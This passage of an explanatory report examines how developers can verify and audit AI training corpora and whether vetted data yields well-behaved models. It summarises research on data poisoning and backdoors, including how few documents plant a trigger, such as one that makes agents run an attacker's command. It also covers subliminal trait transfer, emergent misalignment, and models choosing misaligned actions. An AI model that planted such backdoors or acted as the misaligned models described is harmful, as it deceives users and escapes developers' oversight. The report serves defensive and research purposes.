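| Would a better filter have removed the document? | Not answerable |
| What would the model be like without the document? | Not answerable by retraining, because the rest of the original corpus is no longer complete |

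If the developer deleted only that document, it can still train a new model on the rest of the original corpus, but it cannot repeat the original run for comparison. If it has also deleted many other documents for different reasons, it can do neither.

An exact hash is especially unhelpful for books. A publisher has its own electronic edition, but the file in a pirate library may be a scan with different line breaks and spelling errors, so the two have different hashes even though a reader would call them the same book. The developer could reduce this problem by stripping spaces and punctuation from the text, converting it to lowercase, and hashing short passages, but it would have to do so before deleting the text.

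Keeping hashes can also conflict with the purpose of deletion. Nobody can reconstruct a novel from its hash, but short personal details can be recovered by guessing. A computer that tests 10 million numbers a second can hash all 10 billion possible ten-digit telephone numbers in about 17 minutes and find the one that matches. A hash of a telephone number may therefore still count as personal data. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this guessing as long as the key stays secret. The developer could give the key to an assessor and keep only the keyed hashes.

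If licensed or disputed text is lawful to store, the developer could also encrypt it and leave it with a third party, who would open it only for an authorised investigation. This would preserve far more than a hash does, but it would not satisfy an obligation to destroy the files.

Hashes and records are therefore enough to settle questions about the identity of deleted data, and sometimes about its lineage, but not questions about its content that nobody thought to ask before the deletion.

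### What an outsider can check

The simplest document for an outsider is a bill of materials, which lists a product's components. Software companies use these lists so that customers can check whether a product contains a component with a known fault. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for datasets. An entry for FineWeb could give the exact release, its 96 Common Crawl snapshots, the version of the filter code, the licence and the root hash.

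A bill of materials that lists only "web data" and "licensed books" can be accurate, but it reveals very little because it identifies nothing that anyone could check. When a dataset is made from other datasets, the bill also has to include those sources. OPEN-1B's mix contains DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, so a fault in either matters to anyone who uses the mix, and a complete bill would list the components of both.

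A signed manifest is more precise. It lists files with their hashes, and the developer signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The signature does not prove that the list is accurate or complete, and a developer could sign one manifest for a regulator and a different one for a customer.

Carlini and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from web security, where public logs record the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. Dataset maintainers could record addresses, captions and hashes in a similar log, so that every user could confirm that they had received the same version. Such a log can be stored as a hash tree, whose root is a single hash that depends on every entry. A frontier developer that wants to keep its corpus secret could publish only the root. If it does so before training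 begins, it cannot easily claim afterwards that it used a more acceptable corpus. It can later show individual parts of the tree to an assessor, who can check them against the root.

The developer can also use the tree to prove whether a particular file is in the corpus. If it is, the proof takes about a kilobyte of hashes. To prove that a file is absent, the developer needs a tree with the hashes sorted by value, and shows the two neighbouring entries between which the missing hash would fall. This proof covers only the exact file, so the corpus could still contain a copy with one extra space.

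Government advice supports much of this. In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *AI Data Security* with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends tracking where data came from, using hashes to check that nobody has altered it, signing approved revisions and deleting data securely. It also covers the risk that web addresses in a dataset have new owners. The guidance is voluntary, and a developer can follow it without showing its records to outsiders.

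Neither a bill of materials nor a signed manifest proves that the developer trained the model on the listed data. The developer might have added a second corpus and left it off the list. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud explore ways to provide this evidence, which they call proof of training data.

The developer saves the weights at intervals during training and gives these checkpoints to a verifier, along with the data, its order and the training code. The verifier chooses some of the intervals, repeats the training for each and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. A second test, which needs less computation, relies on models being temporarily better at predicting text they have just trained on. A checkpoint should show this effect for the documents listed in the interval before it. If it does not, the developer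 probably trained on something else.

The computation a verifier needs depends on how small a deception it wants to find. Repeating 20 of 1,000 equal intervals takes 2 per cent of the original computation. If the developer had lied about 100 intervals, the verifier would have about an 88 per cent chance of choosing at least one of them. If the developer had lied about only one, the chance would be 2 per cent, which is a serious weakness if someone wants to hide a small amount of harmful data. The checkpoints also need considerable storage. For a model with a trillion weights, 1,000 of them take up at least 2,000 terabytes, over thirty times as much as the corpus.

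The verifier also needs access to the weights and the text, which a frontier developer would probably grant only to a regulator or a trusted assessor. If the developer has deleted documents for legal reasons, nobody can exactly repeat the training intervals that contained them, so a developer facing both an audit and a destruction order would need to finish the audit first.

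## Checking the content of a corpus with billions of documents

A root hash shows that a corpus has not changed since someone approved it, but not whether the approver overlooked something. Training datasets are now "beyond what humans can scrutinize", as *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi et al., 2026) puts it. Random samples tend to miss rare documents, and a few of these can change how a model behaves. It therefore seems that no check can show that such a corpus meets its requirements.

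Each of these claims is largely true, but the conclusion is too strong. Programs can examine every document even though people cannot, and many useful requirements allow some exceptions.

Reading every document is not feasible. At one document a minute, a billion documents would take about 17 million hours, or more than 9,000 years of full-time work, and the web part of Dolma 3 has three times as many documents.

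### What a random sample can show

Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 harmful ones. The formula for checking SMIRK's labels, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also gives the probability that a random sample of *n* documents contains none of them. Here the harmful share *p* is 0.00000025. For a sample of one million documents the formula gives about 0.78, so the sample has only a 22 per cent chance of containing a harmful document. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the developer needs

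*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 12 million

documents. Reading them would take 200,000 hours, or a year's work for about 110 people. A frontier developer could pay for that, but the sample would contain only about three of the 250 harmful documents on average, and the readers would have to recognise them among 12 million others. If they did, engineers could then search the rest of the corpus for similar text.

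How well sampling works depends on whether the requirement limits the share of harmful documents or their number. The table gives the number of random documents that people would have to check, without finding a harmful one, to be 95 per cent confident that the corpus meets the requirement:

| Requirement | Corpus of 1 million | Corpus of 1 billion | Corpus of 3.15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1% harmful | 299 | 299 | 299 |
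| Less than 0.01% harmful | About 30,000 | About 30,000 | About 30,000 |
| Fewer than 250 harmful documents | About 12,000 | About 12 million | About 38 million |

Corpus size matters only when the limit is on the number, in which case people always have to read about 1.2 per cent of the documents.

### How few documents can matter

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of a model's pretraining data to tamper with the model. If that percentage were 0.1 per cent, the attacker would need to control 260 million tokens in a corpus of 260 billion. The paper studies backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In the main experiment, the trigger made the model produce gibberish.

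The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but backdooring them took no more harmful documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training tokens. The number of harmful examples also mattered much more than their share when the backdoor made the model switch from English to German, and when the team fine-tuned existing models.

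These results have important limits. The backdoors were simple, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and their largest model was far smaller than a frontier model.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complex behaviour, running a command chosen by an attacker, in models that operate a computer. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and then gave them clean post-training. When harmful text made up 0.1 per cent of the corpus, the backdoor survived this post-training. The largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts with one kind of trigger, and on 10.5 per cent with another. In a single training run with only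 2,500 harmful documents, the rate for the weaker trigger was 1.4 per cent, so even ten times 250 documents had little effect on this behaviour.

Other work suggests that the threshold varies. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 harmful examples, whatever share of the data they made up, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a backdoor that changed the sentiment of a model's answers took hold in models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion weights but failed entirely in models with 7 and 70 billion.

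No developer can therefore write a safe number of harmful documents into a requirement. But a limit on the share of harmful documents seems to offer little protection against backdoors. Even a limit of 0.01 per cent would allow 100,000 harmful documents in a billion.

The share does matter for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on corpora with different shares of corrupted text and measured how well they predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, roughly followed

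Δ ≈ *C*εᵃ

where ε is the share of corrupted text, and *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The damage shrinks towards zero as the share does, so a few hundred corrupted documents in a billion should make almost no difference to general quality. A developer who wants to protect quality can set a limit on the share and check it with a sample of modest size.

### Filters that examine every document

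A program that classifies every document avoids the problem of sampling but makes errors. Its recall is the share of harmful documents that it catches, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless documents that it flags by mistake. Suppose a filter with 99 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false alarm rate processes the same billion documents:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 250 harmful documents | About 247 | 2 or 3 |
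| Nearly a billion harmless documents | About 10 million | About 990 million |

Only about one in 40,000 flagged documents is harmful, because harmful documents are so rare that even a low false alarm rate produces far more false detections than correct ones.

This may be acceptable for pretraining. A developer who deletes everything the filter flags loses 1 per cent of the corpus, whereas the developers of DCLM-Baseline discarded over 98 per cent of their pool. The loss is more serious if the deleted documents are mostly about one subject, such as medicine. Having people review the flagged documents before deletion would take over 90 years of full-time work.

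The two or three harmful documents left in the corpus are far fewer than have produced a backdoor in any of these experiments. However, the same filter would leave 250 if the corpus had started with 25,000 harmful documents. Both figures depend on the filter having 99 per cent recall, which is hard to establish.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of six ways to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they used language models to write harmful and harmless ones. The best classifier, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 score of 96 per cent but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller model with a score of 94 per cent.

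Because F1 combines recall with precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful), a filter that scores 94 per cent could have a recall from about 89 to 100 per cent. At 89 per cent, it would miss about 28 of the 250 harmful documents.

Precision also depends on how common harmful documents are in the test. If half the test documents are harmful, a classifier with 94 per cent precision and 94 per cent recall has a false alarm rate of 6 per cent. In the corpus of a billion, it would flag 60 million harmless documents, and its precision would fall almost to zero. A good F1 score on a balanced test therefore gives very little idea of how many documents a filter will wrongly remove from a real corpus.

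Real documents may also differ from those that a model writes for a test. Chen and colleagues used the Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifier as a second step after the small one. The combination failed to reduce the trained model's knowledge of weapons, even though the Sonnet classifier had scored best in the test. They suspect that the synthetic test documents did not resemble real pretraining text closely enough. They also read some of the documents their filter had flagged, and these matched what they wanted to remove. This is evidence of good precision, but checking flagged documents cannot show how many others the filter missed.

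A developer who lowers the score at which a filter removes a document catches more harmful documents but also removes more harmless ones. *FLUX* (2026) notes a similar trade-off in quality filters that use a single classifier, where a stricter threshold for keeping pages gives a purer selection but loses more good pages. The effect of such errors on a trained model is still uncertain. *DETER* (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject but did not systematically vary the quality of its classifier, so it leaves the effect of missed documents unresolved.

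Filters can also remove part of a document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering by token, where a false positive may remove a few words and leave the rest of the page in the corpus. A long medical textbook with one dangerous paragraph would remain mostly intact.

Saving computation also affects recall. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a two-step filter for text about biological threats. According to a blog post of the same name by EleutherAI, a research organisation that worked on the project, a list of blocked terms cleared around 90 per cent of documents with almost no computation. Only documents with two or more of these terms went on to a classifier, so a text that describes a dangerous method without using them never reaches it. Errors in the two steps also add up. If each step caught 95 per cent of the harmful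 documents it received, the whole filter would catch only about 90 per cent.

A topic filter may miss tampering because the harmful text may be about something innocuous. Standard quality filters also seem to help little. Graf and colleagues found that such filters kept 5.5 per cent of pages with planted text and 7.2 per cent of comparable ordinary pages, a difference they did not consider significant. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall to protect against the backdoors they studied, and that developers should also monitor what a model does in use.

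### Searching whole corpora

Many faults are visible without a classifier. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, built tools that count and search, and applied them to ten corpora with more than 35 terabytes of data between them. A single machine with 224 processors did the counting, and a group of servers held the search indexes. Among other things, the team found that:

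- about half the documents in RedPajama, a text corpus, and LAION-2B-en, a collection of image captions, were duplicates;
- 3,877 documents in RedPajama contained nothing but spaces and similar characters;
- nearly 1 per cent of the documents in The Pile, another text corpus, were exactly 8,194 characters long, because someone had cut a collection of mathematics problems to that length;
- a classifier flagged between 1 and 16.5 per cent of documents as toxic, depending on the corpus;
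- mC4-en, a corpus of English web pages, contained an estimated 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers.

The mathematics problems could be found without anyone suspecting them in advance, because document lengths normally form a smooth curve and a large spike at one length is a sign of something unusual. Dolma's developers also learned from these results that their program for removing duplicates had faults, while they were still building the corpus, the predecessor of Dolma 3. A search of the whole corpus can therefore test the preparation software as well as the data.

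Searches for personal details are less reliable because they match patterns, and a product code can look like a phone number. Elazar and colleagues checked 100 random matches of each kind in each corpus by hand. In mC4-en, 92 of the 100 supposed email addresses were real, but only 66 of the phone numbers were. Among the image captions, 7 of 100 supposed phone numbers were real. The check does not show how many real numbers the patterns missed, for example because people had written them in words.

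In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) searched for personal information in DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image links with captions. They downloaded a random 0.1 per cent of it and used programs to read any text in the images and flag possible personal details. Many of the flags were wrong, so they reviewed the flagged items by hand.

They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates. They also estimated that at least 136,000 images in the full collection are résumés of people with a public online presence. That is only about one image in 94,000, but a sample of 12.8 million should still contain around 136 of them. Sampling can therefore measure quite rare content, provided the corpus contains many thousands of examples.

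The estimate is a minimum because the detection tools miss some personal details and the text search focused on English. The sample was also incomplete because 21.4 per cent of the links no longer worked. An audit like this can prove that a corpus breaks a requirement, such as a ban on identity documents, but finding nothing in another corpus would be much weaker evidence that it meets the requirement.

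Hong and colleagues also examined the face blurring that CommonPool's download program applies by default, using locations from a face detector. In a test by the dataset's makers, the detector had a recall of about 91 per cent. Hong and colleagues estimated that it still missed at least 100 million real faces in the full collection of billions of images.

The available figures for different tools are hard to compare because their developers measured different things:

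| Tool | Measured result | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' small classifier for weapons-related text | F1 of 94% | Recall on real documents |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier for educational pages | F1 of 82% | Whether Llama 3's ratings, which it imitates, are right |
| CommonPool's face detector | Recall of 91%, precision of 76% | Performance on kinds of images outside the test |
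| Elazar and colleagues' phone number search in mC4-en | Precision of 66% | Recall |

An assessor should ask for recall and the false alarm rate separately, both measured on real documents from the corpus, and for the number of documents tested. A single accuracy score can hide the error that matters most for a particular requirement.

### Test questions in the training data

Searching a corpus also helps to protect the tests that people later run on the model. Websites often copy public test questions, and a crawler may collect the copies. The model can then memorise answers it is supposed to work out, so the test is no longer independent of the training data.

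Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model can solve 60 per cent of those it has never seen. If 200 questions were in its training data with their answers, and it has memorised them all, its score is

(200 + 0.6 × 800) / 1,000 = 68 per cent

The eight extra points would look like an improvement in ability. On a safety test, an assessor could conclude from them that the model handles dangerous situations well when it has only learned the published examples.

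Elazar and colleagues searched four corpora for the questions in 82 public test sets. For 15 of the sets, at least one corpus contained 5 per cent or more of the test examples. RedPajama was the worst affected. It contained more than half the examples from eight sets and every example from COPA, a test of reasoning about cause and effect. The team describes the other 67 sets as not found.

These figures could be too high or too low as a measure of unfair advantage. The search looked for the questions, not necessarily their answers, and a page might contain all the parts of a question by coincidence. But the search could not find paraphrases or translations, which might help a model almost as much.

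Before training, a developer can remove from the corpus any documents that match test questions, or it can later leave the affected questions out of the score. CommonPool, for example, excludes images that duplicate its test sets. A safer method is to write new questions after the corpus is complete. A root hash of the corpus, published before the questions are written, would show that the developer did not add them later, provided that it trained the model on that corpus.

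A test can become a less independent measure of a model even if none of its questions were copied into the training data. FineWeb's developers chose filters partly by how well small models trained on the filtered data scored on public tests. *FLUX* describes a more direct method, in which a classifier learns to keep documents that resemble the training examples published with such tests. A search for copied test questions might find none in such a corpus, even though its developers selected the text to improve scores on similar questions. An assessor therefore needs to know which tests guided data selection and should use different ones for the final measurement.

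Outsiders can search an open corpus themselves, but with a closed one they have to rely on the developer's account or ask the developer to run the search. Asking might require them to reveal secret test questions, which could then end up in the next model's training data. An assessor could avoid this by using search tools on the developer's premises under an agreement that neither side keeps the other's data.

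### Requirements that a developer can check

The argument from scale is strongest against a requirement that a corpus contain no harmful document of any kind. Developers can set narrower requirements, either by allowing a stated share of exceptions or by limiting the requirement to one topic, list or method. Some of these are easy to check:

| Requirement | Possible check | How much it can establish |
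|---|---|---|
| No document is an exact copy of an item on a given list | Compare the hashes of all documents | Almost certain for exact copies, nothing about edited ones |
| Computer code makes up 20% of the tokens | Count them | Certain, once there is a rule for what counts as code |
| Less than 1% of documents are toxic under written rating rules | Have people rate a random sample | A reliable estimate with a known margin of error |
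| No question from a certain test appears word for word | Search every document | Almost certain for exact wording, nothing about paraphrases |
| A filter catches at least 99% of documents on one dangerous topic | Run it on labelled examples | Good evidence for documents like the examples |
| Fewer than 100 documents on that topic remain | Filter the corpus, then read those it kept with the most suspicious scores | Partial evidence |
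| No document contributes to a hidden backdoor | No reliable check | Very little |

Suppose people check the limit on toxic documents by rating a random sample of 10,000 and find that 70, or 0.7 per cent, are toxic. The true share is then very probably between 0.5 and 0.9 per cent, so the corpus meets the requirement. However, raters have to agree on what counts as toxic, because web text has no defined correct label, and having one is among the conditions for verifying a dataset.

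The requirement for a filter applies to the tool, not the corpus. If a filter catches all 299 documents in a random sample from a large labelled collection, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that it would catch at least 99 per cent of the whole collection. The collection should come from real web pages in every language in the corpus, and the people who compile it should not have helped to build the filter. Even then, the result is weak evidence of how well the filter catches deliberately disguised text.

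Checking how many harmful documents remain is harder, but a filter's scores can reduce the reading required. Suppose 250 harmful documents remain in a billion, and 200 of them are among the 10 million documents with the most suspicious scores. A random sample of about 150,000 from those 10 million has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one. Reading that sample would take 2,500 hours, compared with 200,000 hours for a random sample of the whole corpus with the same chance. The saving depends on the filter ranking most harmful documents near the top, and the remaining 50 would be almost impossible to find this way.

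Even when a requirement covers only one topic, the developer must decide where that topic ends. Chen and colleagues found that aggressive filtering mainly affected a model's knowledge of chemistry and biology. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too closely connected with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. A developer therefore needs written rules for borderline documents, and relevant experts to apply those rules to the labelled examples. The filter can then meet the requirement even if other experts would have set the topic's boundary elsewhere.

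Backdoors remain the hardest case because the developer does not know what to look for. Searching for a known trigger is simple, but an unknown one may look like ordinary text. Controlling who can add documents to the corpus may be more effective than inspecting them afterwards, although this conflicts with collecting text from the open web.

Developers sometimes say they have filtered their data but give too little detail for an outsider to check. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered the pretraining data of an open-weight model for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. For such a claim to be checked, a developer would have to publish or show an assessor the definition of the topic, the filter's threshold, the number of documents removed, and the filter's recall and false alarm rate on a labelled set of real documents. An assessor with access to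 the corpus could then repeat the measurement on new examples.

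## Whether a verified corpus makes a predictable model

A developer with unlimited staff could have experts read every document in its pretraining corpus and every example in its post-training data, and remove whatever they consider false, dangerous or malicious. It could then approve the rest, freeze it, and train a model on exactly that version. In this hypothetical case, no filter has missed anything, and no attacker has slipped in a document that a reader could recognise as harmful.

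The developer now knows a great deal about its data, but to conclude that the model will behave well, it also has to assume that unwanted behaviour comes from items people can recognise as unwanted. This assumption holds for many familiar faults. If a speed network learned from one region's limits in miles per hour, anyone can see from those examples why its answers for that region are wrong. But researchers have found that a model can acquire a trait from data in which a reader sees nothing wrong, and that bad examples on one subject can change a model's behaviour on many others.

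### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered that the student can pick up a preference of the teacher's even when the output has nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

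1. They instruct the teacher to love a certain animal and to think about it all the time.
2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They train the student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction, and ask it for its favourite animal.

In one test, a student model was trained on 10,000 examples generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. A reviewer who read every example would have found only numbers, yet the student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers after training, up from 8.9 per cent before.

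The effect was fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The preference barely transferred when the added set was very small or very large, and it did not transfer at all when they trained all the weights. When they tested the same student without its usual opening instruction, the figure for wolves was only 12.9 per cent.

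Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also traced part of the signal to how often each number occurred. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred with the same frequencies, students with 160 million weights still acquired 40 to 92 per cent as much of the preference. For models with a billion weights, the share was 5 to 36 per cent. A program that counts numbers might therefore detect that such a dataset is unusual, but it could not identify the cause as a liking for wolves.

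The most important limit is that the teacher and student usually have to be related. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) restates Cloud and colleagues' condition that both start from the same pretrained base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between OLMo and Qwen, which are unrelated models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that an ability can pass between copies of the same model. The student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated requests. A student from another model family did not improve, scoring 9.8 per cent before training and 9.5 per cent after.

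Tang and colleagues found exceptions, though mostly weak ones. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher:

| Relation between teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
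| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The strongest results between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

All of these experiments trained existing models further on the output of a single teacher. None pretrained a model from scratch on a web corpus, where text by millions of people would dilute the signal. The risk seems greater in midtraining and post-training, where developers use far more model-written data, some of it from their own earlier models.

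Tang and colleagues also trained students without any text written by the teacher. The student continued ordinary web text itself, and they adjusted its weights to bring its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's. They screened out text that mentioned the animal or associated words. A preference for bears still passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. A reviewer could therefore approve every document in that run without detecting the preference.

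This makes the teacher's identity an essential part of a dataset's provenance, and suggests testing the teacher as well as reading its output. Those tests still would not predict the student's behavior exactly. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), preferences similar to the teacher's often grew more in the student than the teacher's own preference did.

Measuring the data's effect on a model may be more useful than reading the data. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the changes such data would make to a model's weights correlate with the teacher's hidden trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes other attempts to pick out the affected part of an otherwise harmless dataset. An auditor would need a suitable model as well as the dataset to run these checks.

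### Narrow data with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against human intentions or interests.

OpenAI's researchers extended the result to other subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other topics. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct answers to the same kinds of question showed no such change. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), which used medical, financial and sports advice, found that 26.8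 to 34.5 per cent of answers outside the training subject were misaligned.

These datasets consist of bad answers, so the experts in the thought experiment should have rejected them. Emergent misalignment is therefore weaker evidence than subliminal learning against the assumption that bad behaviour has recognisable sources. But it does show that a missed item can cause harm outside its own subject. A developer might tolerate some wrong car advice because they expect nobody to use the model to repair cars, then find that its financial advice has changed too. Reviewers also cannot assume that the errors they miss are the less harmful ones, since Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than blatantly wrong advice.

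In these experiments, mild misalignment appeared only when 25 per cent of the health answers or 75 per cent of the code was bad. An internal pattern of activity linked to misalignment was already stronger at 5 per cent, although behavioural tests still found nothing. A check that kept errors below 1 per cent would therefore seem to leave a wide margin before behaviour changed, but a smaller one before the internal pattern strengthened.

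In ordinary web text, that pattern is most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many such characters during pretraining, and that training on bad answers strengthens them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for the sources of similar patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If this explanation is right, training on bad answers brings out behaviour the model learned partly from documents a reviewer would approve, such as crime novels.

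Emergent misalignment is not inevitable. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training earlier often prevented it. Wang and colleagues reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent by training a misaligned model on correct programming examples for 35 steps, with four examples per step.

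Diluting the bad data also seems to help. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that only one of six models trained on half bad advice and half ordinary conversation was significantly misaligned. But dilution can hide the problem from tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model passed the standard test, then gave misaligned answers when the questions involved fish or the sea. A developer who knows what is in the data can at least design tests based on it.

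Training data can also help predict a model's behavior to some extent. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how far test questions were from the training data in the original model's internal representation. Answers tended to be more misaligned when questions were closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misalignment. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen (2026) had an AI read datasets and forecast the problems they would cause, which it did well above chance. Developers could use such forecasts to decide what to test or remove, though a forecast that is better than chance is much weaker than a verified property.

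Like the work on subliminal learning, these results come mostly from fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. People can read a dataset that small in full, so better reading alone would not have solved the problem.

### Removing knowledge

The evidence better supports a narrower assumption, that a model is unlikely to have precise knowledge found in only a few documents if it never trains on them. *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues' study of biological threats, is the clearest test of this.

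O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. For the most strictly filtered version, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which came to 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. They then tested the models on harmless multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

The questions also needed checking, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, while random guessing should score 25 per cent. The team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On the harder version, filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance in unrelated subjects did not noticeably decline.

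The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps, and the models regained little of it. Safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. An attacker who can run 10,000 steps can probably run more, so the harder part may be collecting the text. The attack dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

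Filtering did not stop models from using information supplied in the question. Filtered models answered well when given a biology paper's summary that contained the answer, and a model with a search tool can fetch such text itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same tool could also find it, so the model may add little. A different safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, blocked these answers, but no defence withstood further training combined with supplied text.

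Filtering has worked less well against tendencies such as toxicity. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small set of documents, while a model needs no such knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. Their explanation is speculative, but it fits the evidence on emergent misalignment.

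### Pretraining text about AI

The subject of AI offers an easier test of whether pretraining text affects a model's tendencies. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off, and a model that answers as an AI assistant might imitate those systems.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* as a baseline and trained three others with different text about AI. One had most such text removed. The other two had about 1 per cent of synthetic text added, describing either misaligned or well-behaved AI systems. The team then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with a choice between two actions. They had written the synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios, and kept the rest as a more independent test. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

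| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so a reviewer who deleted every mention of AI misconduct would have deleted those examples too.

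After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time and the model with good examples 9 per cent. The model with added text about misaligned AI also did better than the unfiltered one, although it had done worse after pretraining. The added text seems to have improved the model once post-training was complete, so nobody can sort documents into good and bad for this purpose without knowing what training will follow.

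The models were small, the team trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in a real task. The added text also did not protect against emergent misalignment. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews related work on adding such text between pretraining and post-training. Some teams found lasting improvements, while another found that the effects tended to disappear when the model learned to reason at length. Text about AI therefore plausibly influences a frontier model's conduct, but the size of the effect is unknown.

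### Tracing an output back to the data

When a model misbehaves, a developer with a frozen corpus can look for the documents responsible. One method searches the corpus for text that matches the model's output, and another estimates each document's influence on that output.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a text-matching tool for the Allen Institute's open models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tool splits the model's output into tokens, finds the longest sequence starting at each word that also occurs in the training data, and drops any match contained in a longer one. In an answer about the singer Celine Dion, for example, it finds the words giving her date of birth.

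The search is fast because it uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted by the text that follows. Because the list is sorted, the search can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has left to check. This takes about 43 steps in a corpus of 6 trillion tokens.

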